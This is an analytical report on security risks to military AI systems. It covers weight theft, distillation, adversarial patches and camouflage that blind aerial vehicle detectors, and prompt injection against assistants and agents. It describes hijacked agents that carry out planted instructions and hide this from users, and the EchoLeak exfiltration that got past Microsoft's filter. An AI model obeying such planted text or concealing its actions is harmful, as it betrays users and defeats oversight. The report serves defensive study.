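By August 2026 the system had grown to more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Army officials told reporters that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review, and that the Army had excluded vendors that could not meet its requirements. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes a recent test in which monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in one application and isolated it automatically while investigators looked for signs of an intrusion. The article does not give the outcome. These are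 large improvements on the system Chiulli described, but they rest on the Army's own account, and no outside tester has published results.

The same officials still worry about delay, and the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* quotes one as saying that the biggest risk to national security was "not moving fast enough". The NGC2 case gives that argument only limited support, because basic access controls and logs are standard in commercial software and, by Luckey's own account, Anduril could add them by turning on features it already had.

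### What a thief gains from stolen weights

A thief with a model's weights can run it without an account, a bill or a record of use. The supplier's usage terms and the filters it runs outside the model no longer have practical effect, and the thief can train the model to stop refusing requests. The supplier cannot withdraw the copy, and it may not know about the theft, because its own model still works.

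A full copy of the weights also makes the original model easier to attack. The attacker can calculate how each small change to an input affects the answer, and so find inputs that fool the model much faster than by trial and error. The attacker may also be able to extract some of the secret data used in fine-tuning, but not the databases a military system consults as it works. Stealing Maven's image classifier, for example, would not give an enemy Maven's satellite images.

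Meta's LLaMA is the best-known case of leaked model weights. In 2023 Meta shared the weights with approved researchers, and within weeks copies were circulating on public sites. The source was someone with authorised access rather than a break-in. The leak did less damage than the leak of a military model would, since Meta later released the weights of newer versions itself.

RAND, an American research institute, set out five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), each based on the attackers that a laboratory at that level should be able to stop.

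| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
| 5 | The same states' highest-priority operations |

There is little public evidence of how secure laboratories were in 2026. When Anthropic introduced stronger security in May 2025, it said that the measures should stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but it did not claim protection against sophisticated insiders or a state that specifically targeted the company. That is close to level 3, though level 3 requires more protection against insiders. No leading laboratory appears to have published independent evidence that it meets level 4, and RAND considered level 5 impossible at the time without further research and government help.

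This leaves a serious gap for defence users, because foreign intelligence services are the most likely to steal a military model. A supplier may also overestimate its own security, as in the MORSECORP case.

A laboratory can slow the theft of a large model by limiting outgoing traffic from the machines that store it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy it in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. At a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take more than 18 days, giving security staff much longer to notice. The limit would not stop an insider from carrying the model out on a disk.

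### Copying abilities through ordinary queries

Distillation transfers one model's abilities to another without access to the weights. The copier sends many questions to the stronger model, called the teacher, and trains a weaker model, the student, to give similar answers. The student has its own weights and only approximates the teacher. It learns best on the subjects the copier asked about most, and it will usually miss behaviour that no question brought out.

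Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but the dispute over distillation concerns companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of sending millions of queries through thousands of fraudulent accounts. A White House memo called the interfaces through which software queries American models an "unprotected pipeline".

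Stealing a model's weights requires breaking into a protected system, which the owner can try to keep closed. A distiller needs only the model's answers, and can get them by using the service much as a paying customer would. The supplier can make distillation slower and more expensive by verifying customers, limiting their queries and looking for groups of accounts that behave alike, but it cannot prevent distillation completely while it sells answers.

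Elbaum argues that distillation probably explains much of China's progress. He notes that the lead of the top American models over the top Chinese ones on a popular leaderboard shrank from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%, although the United States has about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI computing power and China has about 15%. He admits that the effect of distillation is hard to measure. He reaches his conclusion by elimination, so it would be weaker if better engineering or rented foreign computers explained some of the progress. A leaderboard for general chat is also weak evidence of how well models perform in military work.

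Distillation threatens a military advantage more than it threatens a particular military system. A distiller cannot reach a copy of Claude or Gemini running on an air-gapped network, or anything that copy learned from military data. But a distiller could practise attacks on the distilled model, since an input that fools one model sometimes fools a similar one.

To protect the advantage, Elbaum wants the department to place staff inside AI companies and negotiate exclusive access to powerful models before they go on public sale. June's executive order, with its voluntary 30 days of early government access, could be a starting point. But if new models reach GenAI.mil as slowly as ChatGPT did, the 30 days would end long before most soldiers could use the models.

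### Ordinary faults and faults specific to AI

Most of the documented cases involve ordinary software faults. NCSC New Zealand similarly says that most infrastructure and hardware risks mirror those of conventional systems.

| Weakness | Specific to AI? | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| Model files that run code | Mostly no | Formats that store only numbers |
| Packages with copied names | No | Fixed versions from an approved store |
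| Missing access controls and logs | No | Standard security settings |
| Unqualified escorts | No | Qualified staff and independent checks |
| Altered chat templates | Partly | Comparison with the developer's original |
| Stolen weights | Partly | Access limits before the theft, none after it |
| Backdoors that appear after compression | Yes | Tests on the compressed version, which can still miss them |
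| Distillation | Yes | None that is complete, only delay and higher cost |

The altered template is partly an ordinary software problem, because a file comparison will catch it, but it does damage only because a language model follows instructions wherever they come from. Weight theft also involves an ordinary break-in, but replacing the weights would require training a different model, which is much harder than changing a stolen password.

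Loose regulation probably affects the ordinary faults more than those specific to AI. Fixes have existed for years, but developers skip them because they take time and buyers seldom ask for them. An inspector could check in an afternoon whether a system keeps logs or accepts pickle files. The escort programme shows the risk of relying on paperwork alone, since Microsoft had government authorisation throughout.

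## Physical objects and signals that mislead machine vision

An enemy without access to a model's files, servers or training data can still alter the scene in front of its cameras. This can make a targeting aid miss a vehicle or report one that isn't there. Altered inputs that cause such errors are called adversarial examples. They exploit weaknesses in machine learning itself rather than a lapse in a supplier's security.

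### Why many tiny changes add up

A computer stores a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Call this list x. The attacker adds a second list, δ, and the model receives x + δ. To keep the change hard to see, the attacker allows no pixel to move by more than a small amount ε:

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and reports a vehicle if the total is above zero. The attacker can lower the score by slightly darkening every pixel with a positive weight and slightly brightening every pixel with a negative one. Each pixel then takes ε|wᵢ| off the score, so the whole image takes off:

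ε × (number of pixels) × (mean absolute weight)

If an image has 10,000 pixels, the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the score shifts by 0.02 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 2.0. A change of 0.02 is about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, which few people would notice. An image that scored 1.5 would score −0.5 after the change, and the classifier would no longer report the vehicle.

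Random noise of the same strength has a much smaller effect because most of the changes cancel out. If all the weights have the same size and each pixel moves up or down by 0.02 at random, the typical shift is 0.02 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth of the shift the attacker produced. A model can therefore do well on test images with random noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the noise.

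A deep network stacks many of these sums with non-linear steps between them, so the effect of changing one pixel depends on the others. For small changes to the image, though, many networks behave almost like the simple classifier, so an attacker who has the weights can build up the alteration in small steps, recalculating the effect of each pixel after every step. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the weakness to this near-linear behaviour, according to *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026).

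That explanation may be incomplete. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a theory that separates attacks on irrelevant features, such as the background, from attacks on the features a model should use. A model that has learned to ignore the road around a car could still misjudge the car if its roof were altered.

### Patches, paint and interference with sensors

Outdoors, an attacker cannot adjust each pixel separately. A printed patch can change colours by any amount, but only within a small area such as a car roof. Paint or film can cover the whole vehicle, and a decoy gives the model a false object to find. An attacker can also obscure the view with smoke or move vehicles when the light is poor. Errors caused by bad weather alone are a separate problem, as are written instructions in a scene, which may mislead a model that reads text.

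Interference acts directly on the sensor. A laser can dazzle a camera, and carefully timed pulses can create false points in the output of a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from Germany's Fraunhofer IOSB institute, cites earlier work in which people wearing aerogel patterns fooled detectors that use thermal cameras.

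A pattern designed on a screen loses much of its detail when it is printed and then photographed by an enemy's camera. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed colours were about 46% less vivid than the ones they had requested. In their typical overhead image, each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a two-metre decal was only about 36 pixels wide.

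The pattern also has to work on different vehicles and from different angles, so attackers usually optimise it over many random views, which makes it weaker. Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate printable pattern for each of 24 images, and every one succeeded. A single printable pattern for all vehicles succeeded on 10 of the 24. Published pictures in which a small patch hides a whole vehicle from detection software may therefore show a pattern that would fail on other images.

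### Results in simulation, on recorded images and outdoors

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, inserted patches into recorded aerial images of a side street. The detector's mean average precision, a score that falls when it misses objects or raises false alarms, was 56.2% without a patch and 6.0% with an optimised patch on each car's roof. A random pattern of the same size reduced the score to 20.0%, so about 36 points of the 50-point fall came from simply covering part of the roof. Woo and Lee also had full access to the detector, which a real enemy might not have.

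Shrestha and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,534 views of three vehicles in a simulated city. Seven of the models label the pixels that belong to a vehicle, and four are detectors that draw a box around it. The worst-affected pixel-labelling model lost the vehicle in 76.8% of the cases where it had previously found it, compared with 17.3% for an ordinary design of the same size. For the detectors, optimising the pattern never added more than 2.6 percentage points. On a box truck, an object on the bare roof could instead help one model recognise the truck. A plain grey square improved that model's outline of the truck in 96% of the images.

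On one of the models that the attackers could inspect, the attack's success rate in near-overhead views fell from 69.1% at heights of 19–30 metres to 3.6% at 50–63 metres. It also fell to zero when the camera was more than 60 degrees from vertical.

The same researchers then printed the decal and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles. It failed in all 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated heights. That is too few pairs to rule out the 12.1% success rate the simulation had predicted for near-overhead views, since even a decal that worked 13.3% of the time would have a 5% chance of failing 21 times in a row. At a height below the simulated range, the decal worked in one of two usable pairs.

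Covering the whole vehicle may work better, because it leaves fewer angles from which a camera can see an unaltered surface. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes tests with patterned film on a 1:18-scale vehicle, photographed from different angles and distances. The attack succeeded 66–73% of the time against three families of model, though less often than in simulation. Neither of these physical tests used a full-size vehicle or an aircraft.

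The main outdoor evidence comes from an older study, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), in which Du, Chen and colleagues filmed real cars with and without printed patches. According to a table by Woo and Lee, roof patches in this test reduced the detector's confidence to 20–34% of its usual level on a side street filmed from about 40 metres up, and to 21–75% in a car park filmed by a drone at about 60 metres.

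On the side street, patches laid on the ground around a car were less effective than roof patches, leaving 43% of the usual confidence in one test and 75% in another. On Woo and Lee's recorded images, the ground patches reduced confidence more than the roof patches did. A small placement error probably matters more for a ground patch, because a roof patch moves with the car. A defence user that tested only on recorded images could prepare for the wrong attack.

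### Why an attack on a public model can work on a private one

Transfer means that an attack prepared on one model also works on another. Attacks transfer because models trained for the same task on similar images often rely on similar features. In the linear example, suppose a private classifier's weights are the same size as the public classifier's and have the same sign for 70% of the pixels. The 7,000 pixels with matching signs lower the private model's score by 1.4, and the other 3,000 raise it by 0.6. The attack still shifts the score by 0.8, about 40 times as much as random noise does, although the attacker has never seen the private model.

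Wang and colleagues tested a detector built much as a defence user might build one. They fine-tuned a copy of YOLOv3, a widely available detector already trained to find cars from above, on 780 images of one street. A patch prepared on the original reduced the copy's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.36. Detectors usually ignore anything below 0.50, so the copy would have missed many of the cars. Fine-tuning improved detection on that street but left much of the original's weakness in place.

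| Source | Attack prepared on | Model attacked | Result | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | YOLOv3 | Fine-tuned copy, side street | Confidence fell from 0.96 to 0.36 | Recorded images |
| Wang and colleagues | YOLOv3 | Fine-tuned copy, car park | Confidence fell from 0.94 to 0.55 | Recorded drone images |
| Wang and colleagues | YOLOv3 | Smaller, newer YOLOv11n | Confidence fell from 0.66 to 0.55 | Recorded images |
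| *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* | YOLOv10b | Four generations of YOLO | Average precision fell by 0.37 on average | Computer-generated people |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Two public models | Nine other models | Optimised pattern added 0.4 to 59.6 percentage points | Simulation |

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that its vehicle camouflage lowered a measure of detection accuracy by at least 47.1% on models the attackers had not used to develop it. The detectors' confidence also dropped clearly when the researchers projected the patterns onto physical model vehicles.

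Transfer usually weakens when the private model has a different design, as the YOLOv11n result suggests, but the worst-affected model in the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues was one the attackers had not used. The Fraunhofer patterns looked like ordinary military camouflage and cut average precision from 0.70 to 0.26 in the best case, but repainting the same shapes in different colours removed most of the effect. Fading or dirt might therefore spoil a pattern in the field, though the researchers did not test real clothing.

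Real attacks may also work less well than these experiments suggest. Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the same training images as the defender. A real enemy might have to guess the camera, the height and the confidence threshold, and would have to watch what the other side did to learn whether the pattern worked.

Even so, building military systems on public models lets an enemy use those models to develop attacks. It can test thousands of patterns in private and print only the best. Stolen weights would help further. In the side-street test, the fine-tuned copy's confidence fell to 0.14 when the attackers had the copy itself. Outsiders do not know which public models, if any, Maven's image classifiers are based on. A defence user could reduce the danger by keeping its choice of model secret or by changing models regularly, but a replacement from the same family might have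 the same weakness.

### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training adds images altered to mislead the model to its training data. At each step, the software searches for the alteration that most reduces the current model's accuracy, then adjusts the weights to resist it. The search slows training, and the model can become less accurate on unaltered images. Wang and colleagues cite accuracy losses of up to 20% on such images, and one detector lost 36% of its mean average precision. When they tried the method on a few hundred images, training was unstable and the results were bad. This is a serious drawback for an armed force with few labelled pictures of a rare enemy vehicle.

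ARMOR, a less resource-intensive method, blacks out the background in some training images and puts random patches on the cars. Against the transferred patch, it kept average confidence at 0.73, compared with 0.31–0.48 for the other defences tested. In outdoor images of cars with printed patches, ARMOR scored 0.75 and ordinary fine-tuning 0.38. But the strongest attack designed against ARMOR reduced its confidence to 0.48. ARMOR also did worse on blurred images with no patch, where its confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for ordinary fine-tuning. A camera on a fast drone may produce many such images.

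Software designed to find and mask patches can miss smooth ones. In one side-street example, the best such tool masked only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car underneath.

A certified bound is a mathematical proof that no alteration within a stated limit can change the answer. The proof is easy for the linear classifier: alterations with ε = 0.02 can shift the score by at most 2.0, so they cannot change the answer for any image that scores above 2.0. Deep networks need more elaborate methods, such as randomised smoothing, which runs the model on many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers. This can take thousands of runs per frame. At 25 frames a second, even 1,000 copies per frame would mean 25,000 runs a second, too many for most small drones. The proof also covers only the kind of change it assumes. A limit of 0.02 per pixel does not cover a patch that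 turns white pixels black, and Wang and colleagues note that a certified defence made for patches fails against several patches or large ones.

Using several types of sensor can force an attacker to fool more than one. A pattern printed in ordinary ink might hide a lorry from a colour camera but leave its engine visible to a thermal one. Extra sensors add cost, weight and power use, and the system needs a rule for when they disagree. If it reports a vehicle only when both sensors detect it, an attacker can hide the vehicle by fooling either sensor. Reporting a vehicle when either sensor detects one makes hiding harder, but it produces more false alarms and makes decoys more effective.

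### What GARD and SABER set out to learn

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has run two programmes on these attacks. It announced one of them, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), in 2019. Many defences at the time worked against one known attack but failed against others. GARD aimed to find out why models are vulnerable and whether a defence could work against broad classes of attack. The programme also funded shared tools for testing defences, including a collection of photographs of printed patches in real scenes.

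The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), examines whether the attacks work on military systems. DARPA's *SABER* acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings, and that the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could inspect the model.

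DARPA's SABER programme is building a red team to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme with repeated exercises in battlefield conditions. The red team will combine different kinds of attack, because an enemy could use a printed patch and hack a network at the same time. According to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team must consider effects on several sensors, including cameras and lidar on the ground vehicle and colour and thermal cameras on the aircraft.

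DARPA also plans to give the attackers different amounts of information about each system. This could help show how much an enemy gains from knowing the underlying model, which matters for any army that buys a commercial model. Proposals were due in May 2025, so the work should continue into 2027. No results appear to be public.

### Whether cheap decoys work as well

Armies have hidden vehicles under nets and built dummy ones for generations, so an enemy may see little reason to develop ways of misleading machine vision specifically. In 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukrainian replicas of American rocket launchers, some of them wooden, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. No patch experiment has shown a comparable result. A good replica also fools people, whereas an analyst will still recognise a car with a strange pattern on its roof.

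Some measurements support the sceptic. In Woo and Lee's test, a random patch caused most of the damage. Shrestha and colleagues found that placing any object on the vehicle accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success against detectors, so an attacker facing those detectors might do nearly as well with an ordinary object such as a tarpaulin.

The car-park test by Wang and colleagues gave a different result with a better-trained detector. A random patch lowered the fine-tuned model's average confidence only from 0.94 to 0.93, while the optimised one lowered it to 0.55. As defence users train their models to ignore clutter, plain coverings may stop working sooner than optimised patterns. None of these studies compared an optimised pattern with a traditional net or dummy vehicle, so they don't show which is more cost-effective for an army.

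The answer also depends on whether people review every image or only what the software marks. A decoy triggers a detection, which an analyst may then check and recognise as a fake. A patch that works prevents detection, so analysts who see only what the software marks do not look at the image, even if they could easily have spotted the vehicle in it. Systems that process too many images for people to review are therefore more exposed to hidden vehicles than the comparison with decoys suggests. An army could also combine the two methods by printing adversarial camouflage on real vehicles and leaving the dummies in plain paint.

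## Hidden instructions that redirect language models and agents

An attacker can mislead a language model with ordinary sentences rather than a printed pattern. In prompt injection, a model obeys instructions planted in text it reads. The injection is indirect when the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something it will later process, such as a web page or an email. When the target is an agent, researchers often call the result agent hijacking.

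Unlike a jailbreak, an injected instruction does not have to make a model break its safety rules. Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless when given to a chatbot but dangerous when given to an agent that can write to a database.

### Why the model cannot keep orders and data apart

Before an assistant answers, software joins the developer's standing instructions (s), the user's request (u) and any documents (d) into one sequence of tokens. The model then calculates the probability of each possible next token:

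P(next token | s, u, d)

The user wants the document (d) to supply facts, and only the system prompt (s) and the user's message (u) to supply instructions. But the model processes all three with the same weights, so a command in the document can change the answer just as a command from the user can. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to prioritise instructions in s and u. Those markers are also tokens, so the model only learns a tendency to follow them, which unusual wording can overcome.

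The model can't ignore every instruction in a document, because an officer may attach a template and ask the model to follow it, or forward an order and ask for help carrying it out. Whether the model should follow instructions in the text depends on what the officer intended.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why language models lack the usual remedy for confusing data with instructions. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a website field, and the database runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command first and pass the visitor's text separately as a value. The database never treats that value as a command, whatever it contains.

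A language model has no equivalent, and David C doubts that it ever will. He describes it as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an attacker can manipulate into using privileges the attacker lacks. A developer can retrain the model to resist a known attack, but this only makes the attack less likely to succeed.

### A planted report in a staff office

Suppose a staff officer asks an AI assistant each morning to summarise 200 open-source reports about a foreign port. An enemy controls one of the websites and has added an instruction, in text the same colour as the page, for AI systems to describe fuel deliveries as routine. The officer wouldn't see the instruction, but the software that collects the article copies it along with the visible text.

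The model may ignore the passage, or it may point it out and so alert the officer. If the model follows the instruction, the summary mentions the fuel only as part of normal supplies. The rest of the summary is accurate, so the officer has little reason to open that article, and the headquarters might cancel a surveillance flight. If the assistant could also edit the surveillance schedule, the passage could instruct it to remove the port, and the port would then come off the schedule without a person deciding to remove it.

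*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar case. A user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing message contained instructions for the assistant to mark an important deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary. In a successful attack, the assistant did both and gave the user an ordinary-looking answer.

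Low success rates offer less protection than they seem to. If one planted document succeeds 1% of the time, and the assistant reads 200 planted documents independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

At a success rate of 0.1% per document, the chance would still be 18%. To keep it below 1%, the rate would have to be no more than about one in 20,000. If only one of the 200 documents is planted, the chance stays at 1%.

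In practice, attempts are seldom independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test in which strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Independent attempts with the same starting rate would have succeeded 38% of the time within ten and 99% within 100. Some situations probably resist an attack however often it is repeated, while in others it succeeds quickly. The 87% is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast, although an enemy who varies the wording could come nearer to it.

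### How the harm grows with access

| What the assistant can do | What a planted instruction could cause |
|---|---|
| Write summaries | A false or missing statement that a person then acts on |
| Read private mail and files | Sensitive details in an answer, or in anything that leaves the system |
| Send mail | Leaks to outsiders, or fraudulent messages from a real officer's account |
| Write and run code | A hidden flaw in software, or a malicious program on the user's machine |
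| Use command tools | A changed task, a deleted track or supplies sent to the wrong unit |
| Remember earlier conversations | The same instruction taking effect again days later |

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested several of these outcomes on a model from 2024. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how testers planted instructions for an agent to run a program from an untrusted address, send a user's cloud files to a stranger, or write a personalised fraudulent email to everyone the user was due to meet. The testers often succeeded with all three. They considered the malicious program especially dangerous because it worked often and could enable an ordinary cyberattack.

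Permissions are more dangerous in combination. If an assistant reads text from outsiders, can open private files and has some way to send data out, an attacker can use it to steal those files. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's mail and documents.

The attacker only had to send the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential data, follow the instructions and put some of the data into the address of an image. The user's software then automatically tried to load the image, which sent the data out without the user clicking anything. Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, but the researchers got past it by wording the email as if it were meant for a human reader.

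Microsoft fixed the service on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. The fix closed that route for everyone at once, an advantage of a hosted service over an isolated copy, but it did not give the underlying model a way to separate instructions from data.

### How often hijacking succeeds

The email case that Dziemian and colleagues tested came from a public competition in hijacking agents. The security company Gray Swan ran it with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios, without knowing which model they were attacking. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

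The attacks succeeded 8,648 times and worked on every model at least once. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant, with 0.5% of attacks succeeding, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least, with 8.5%. Agents that used office-style tools were easier to hijack (4.8%) than coding agents (2.5%).

Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for a single exchange, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, while a real attacker would have to guess both. But the rates also include beginners' attempts and rough drafts, and a skilled attacker with a finished attack would do better than the average participant.

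Attacks that beat one model can also work on others. When the researchers reran 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 on the other models, they succeeded 44–81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3, a more vulnerable model, worked on Opus 4.5. A single template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit weaknesses in how models in general follow instructions. An enemy could therefore practise on a public model, as with camouflage against image classifiers.

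Most of the models in that competition now have successors. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported results on 28 newer scenarios from Gray Swan, using attacks chosen because they worked on several models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used a larger set from the same source. The table also includes a computer-use test that VentureBeat reported in February.

| Source | Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
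|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% within 25 |
| The Decoder | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, no safeguards | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Anthropic | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | 27.0% within 15 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | 8.5% within 15 |

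Newer models from both companies resist known attacks much better than their predecessors did. But the two sets of results are not directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20.0% in Anthropic's test and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the table does not establish that Astra is about four times as easy to hijack as Opus 5. Each developer also decides which tests to publish. A defence user could require every bidder's model to be tested against the same attacks, chosen by someone other than the bidders. This would show which models are most vulnerable, though it would not remove the weakness.

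Testing a model only against a fixed set of attacks can also make it look safer than it is. CAISI found that the strongest existing attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time. Its testers and their British counterparts then developed new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the team had not used to develop it.

Anthropic therefore also tests its models against attackers that adjust their methods. In one coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the scenarios, and this second figure matters more when an enemy can keep trying.

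A model's resistance to hidden instructions can vary greatly between kinds of work. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did almost as well as Opus 5 on the Gray Swan attacks, with an attack success rate of 2.6% within 15 attempts. But when Mythos 5 operated a web browser without safeguards, 29.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 3.7% for Opus 5. A defence user therefore needs test results for the tools its own staff will connect to the model.

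No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 browser scenarios when Anthropic's strongest safeguards were switched on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* was optimistic about this result, though it noted that OpenAI had conceded in December that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real tasks, zero failures in 129 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a vulnerability in up to about 2.3% of real tasks. The safeguards are also part of Anthropic's own products, so a military copy of the model in a government cloud has them only if someone installs them.

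### Sensitive data in a shared assistant

An assistant can expose data even if nobody hijacks it. GenAI.mil collects questions, uploads and saved projects from a large part of the US defence workforce, and a spy with access to many accounts could combine them. Even if each item is unclassified, together they might reveal where a force is short of parts or preparing to move. US rules allow officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals something sensitive that the separate items do not. Officials can apply that rule to a document they are about to file, but an assistant can produce a new compilation in response to any question.

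*The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* cites research in which people often disclosed more to conversational software than to other people or questionnaires. The effect was strongest when the software felt anonymous and non-judgmental, so it may be weaker on a military system that requires a login. The article also gives the example of military enthusiasts who repeatedly posted restricted material on the forums of War Thunder, a video game, to win arguments. This shows that people can be careless with secrets on any convenient platform, but it does not show that chatbots make them more careless.

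Even rare mistakes matter with this many users. If one in 10,000 of the roughly 500,000 near-daily users of generative AI entered something too sensitive on a given day, there would be 50 incidents. The real rate is not public.

ChatGPT and xAI's Grok are both accredited for GenAI.mil at Impact Level 5. The hosting controls behind that accreditation, such as encryption and logging, make it harder for an outsider to access stored conversations. They do not show whether a planted document can redirect the model, whether a user has pasted in something secret, or whether an answer is more sensitive than the material it draws on.

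A hijacked assistant can pass every one of these controls because it acts through a genuine officer's account and over approved connections. An air gap would stop it from sending files to an outside server but would not prevent the altered summary in the staff office, since someone has to bring the open-source reports onto the isolated network for the assistant to read.

### Filters, training and separation

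Filters examine incoming text for planted instructions. Blocking particular phrases does little good because, as David C notes, an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. Filters that use a model to judge the text work better. In Anthropic's coding test, they cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4. For Mythos 5, the success rate fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. A stricter filter would also block more genuine material.

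Developers can train a model to resist malicious instructions. This has worked best against direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives GPT-5.6 Sol a failure rate of about 0.05% on direct attacks and 3.77% on instructions hidden in content. OpenAI reports that Astra reduced the second rate to 0.21%. However, OpenAI generated the training and test attacks with the same automated approach, so the result may overstate how well Astra resists unfamiliar attacks. Astra's 8.5% failure rate on Gray Swan's attacks supports this concern, although that test allows 15 attempts.

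Developers can also mark untrusted text more clearly. Microsoft does this with a technique called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, but it still depends on the model following the marks. Microsoft's FIDES system instead uses information-flow control, in which ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses of it. For example, the software can refuse a request to send a file if untrusted text influenced the request, regardless of the model's output.

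Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich took a similar approach in 2025. One model plans the work from the user's request alone, and another reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools. Their system completed 77% of tasks in a standard test with guaranteed protection against certain attacks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. That reduction seems acceptable for an agent with access to command tools.

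Separation protects actions better than content. A summary must depend on its source reports, so no rule can block all their influence on it. In the staff office, software could have the model read each report in a separate session and return only fixed items, such as the number of fuel deliveries. The planted passage could then falsify the entry for its own report but could not easily affect how the model read the other 199. The officer would lose some of the nuance of a free-form summary.

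### Permissions and human approval

David C recommends a rule from the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that reads the open web would then have the rights of an anonymous stranger, who may not edit a surveillance schedule or open an officer's mail. Any full set of controls should include limits on permissions, which work even when the model obeys the attacker completely. But these limits also remove much of an agent's value, because an officer whose assistant may read outside mail but not answer it must still write the replies.

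Human approval could restore some of that value. OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when to stop and ask the user. In simulated offices, the policy reduced unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. The test used ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions rather than planted text, so it mainly measured how often agents exceed their orders without an attacker. The policy also relies on the model to decide when to ask, and a hijacked model might not ask.

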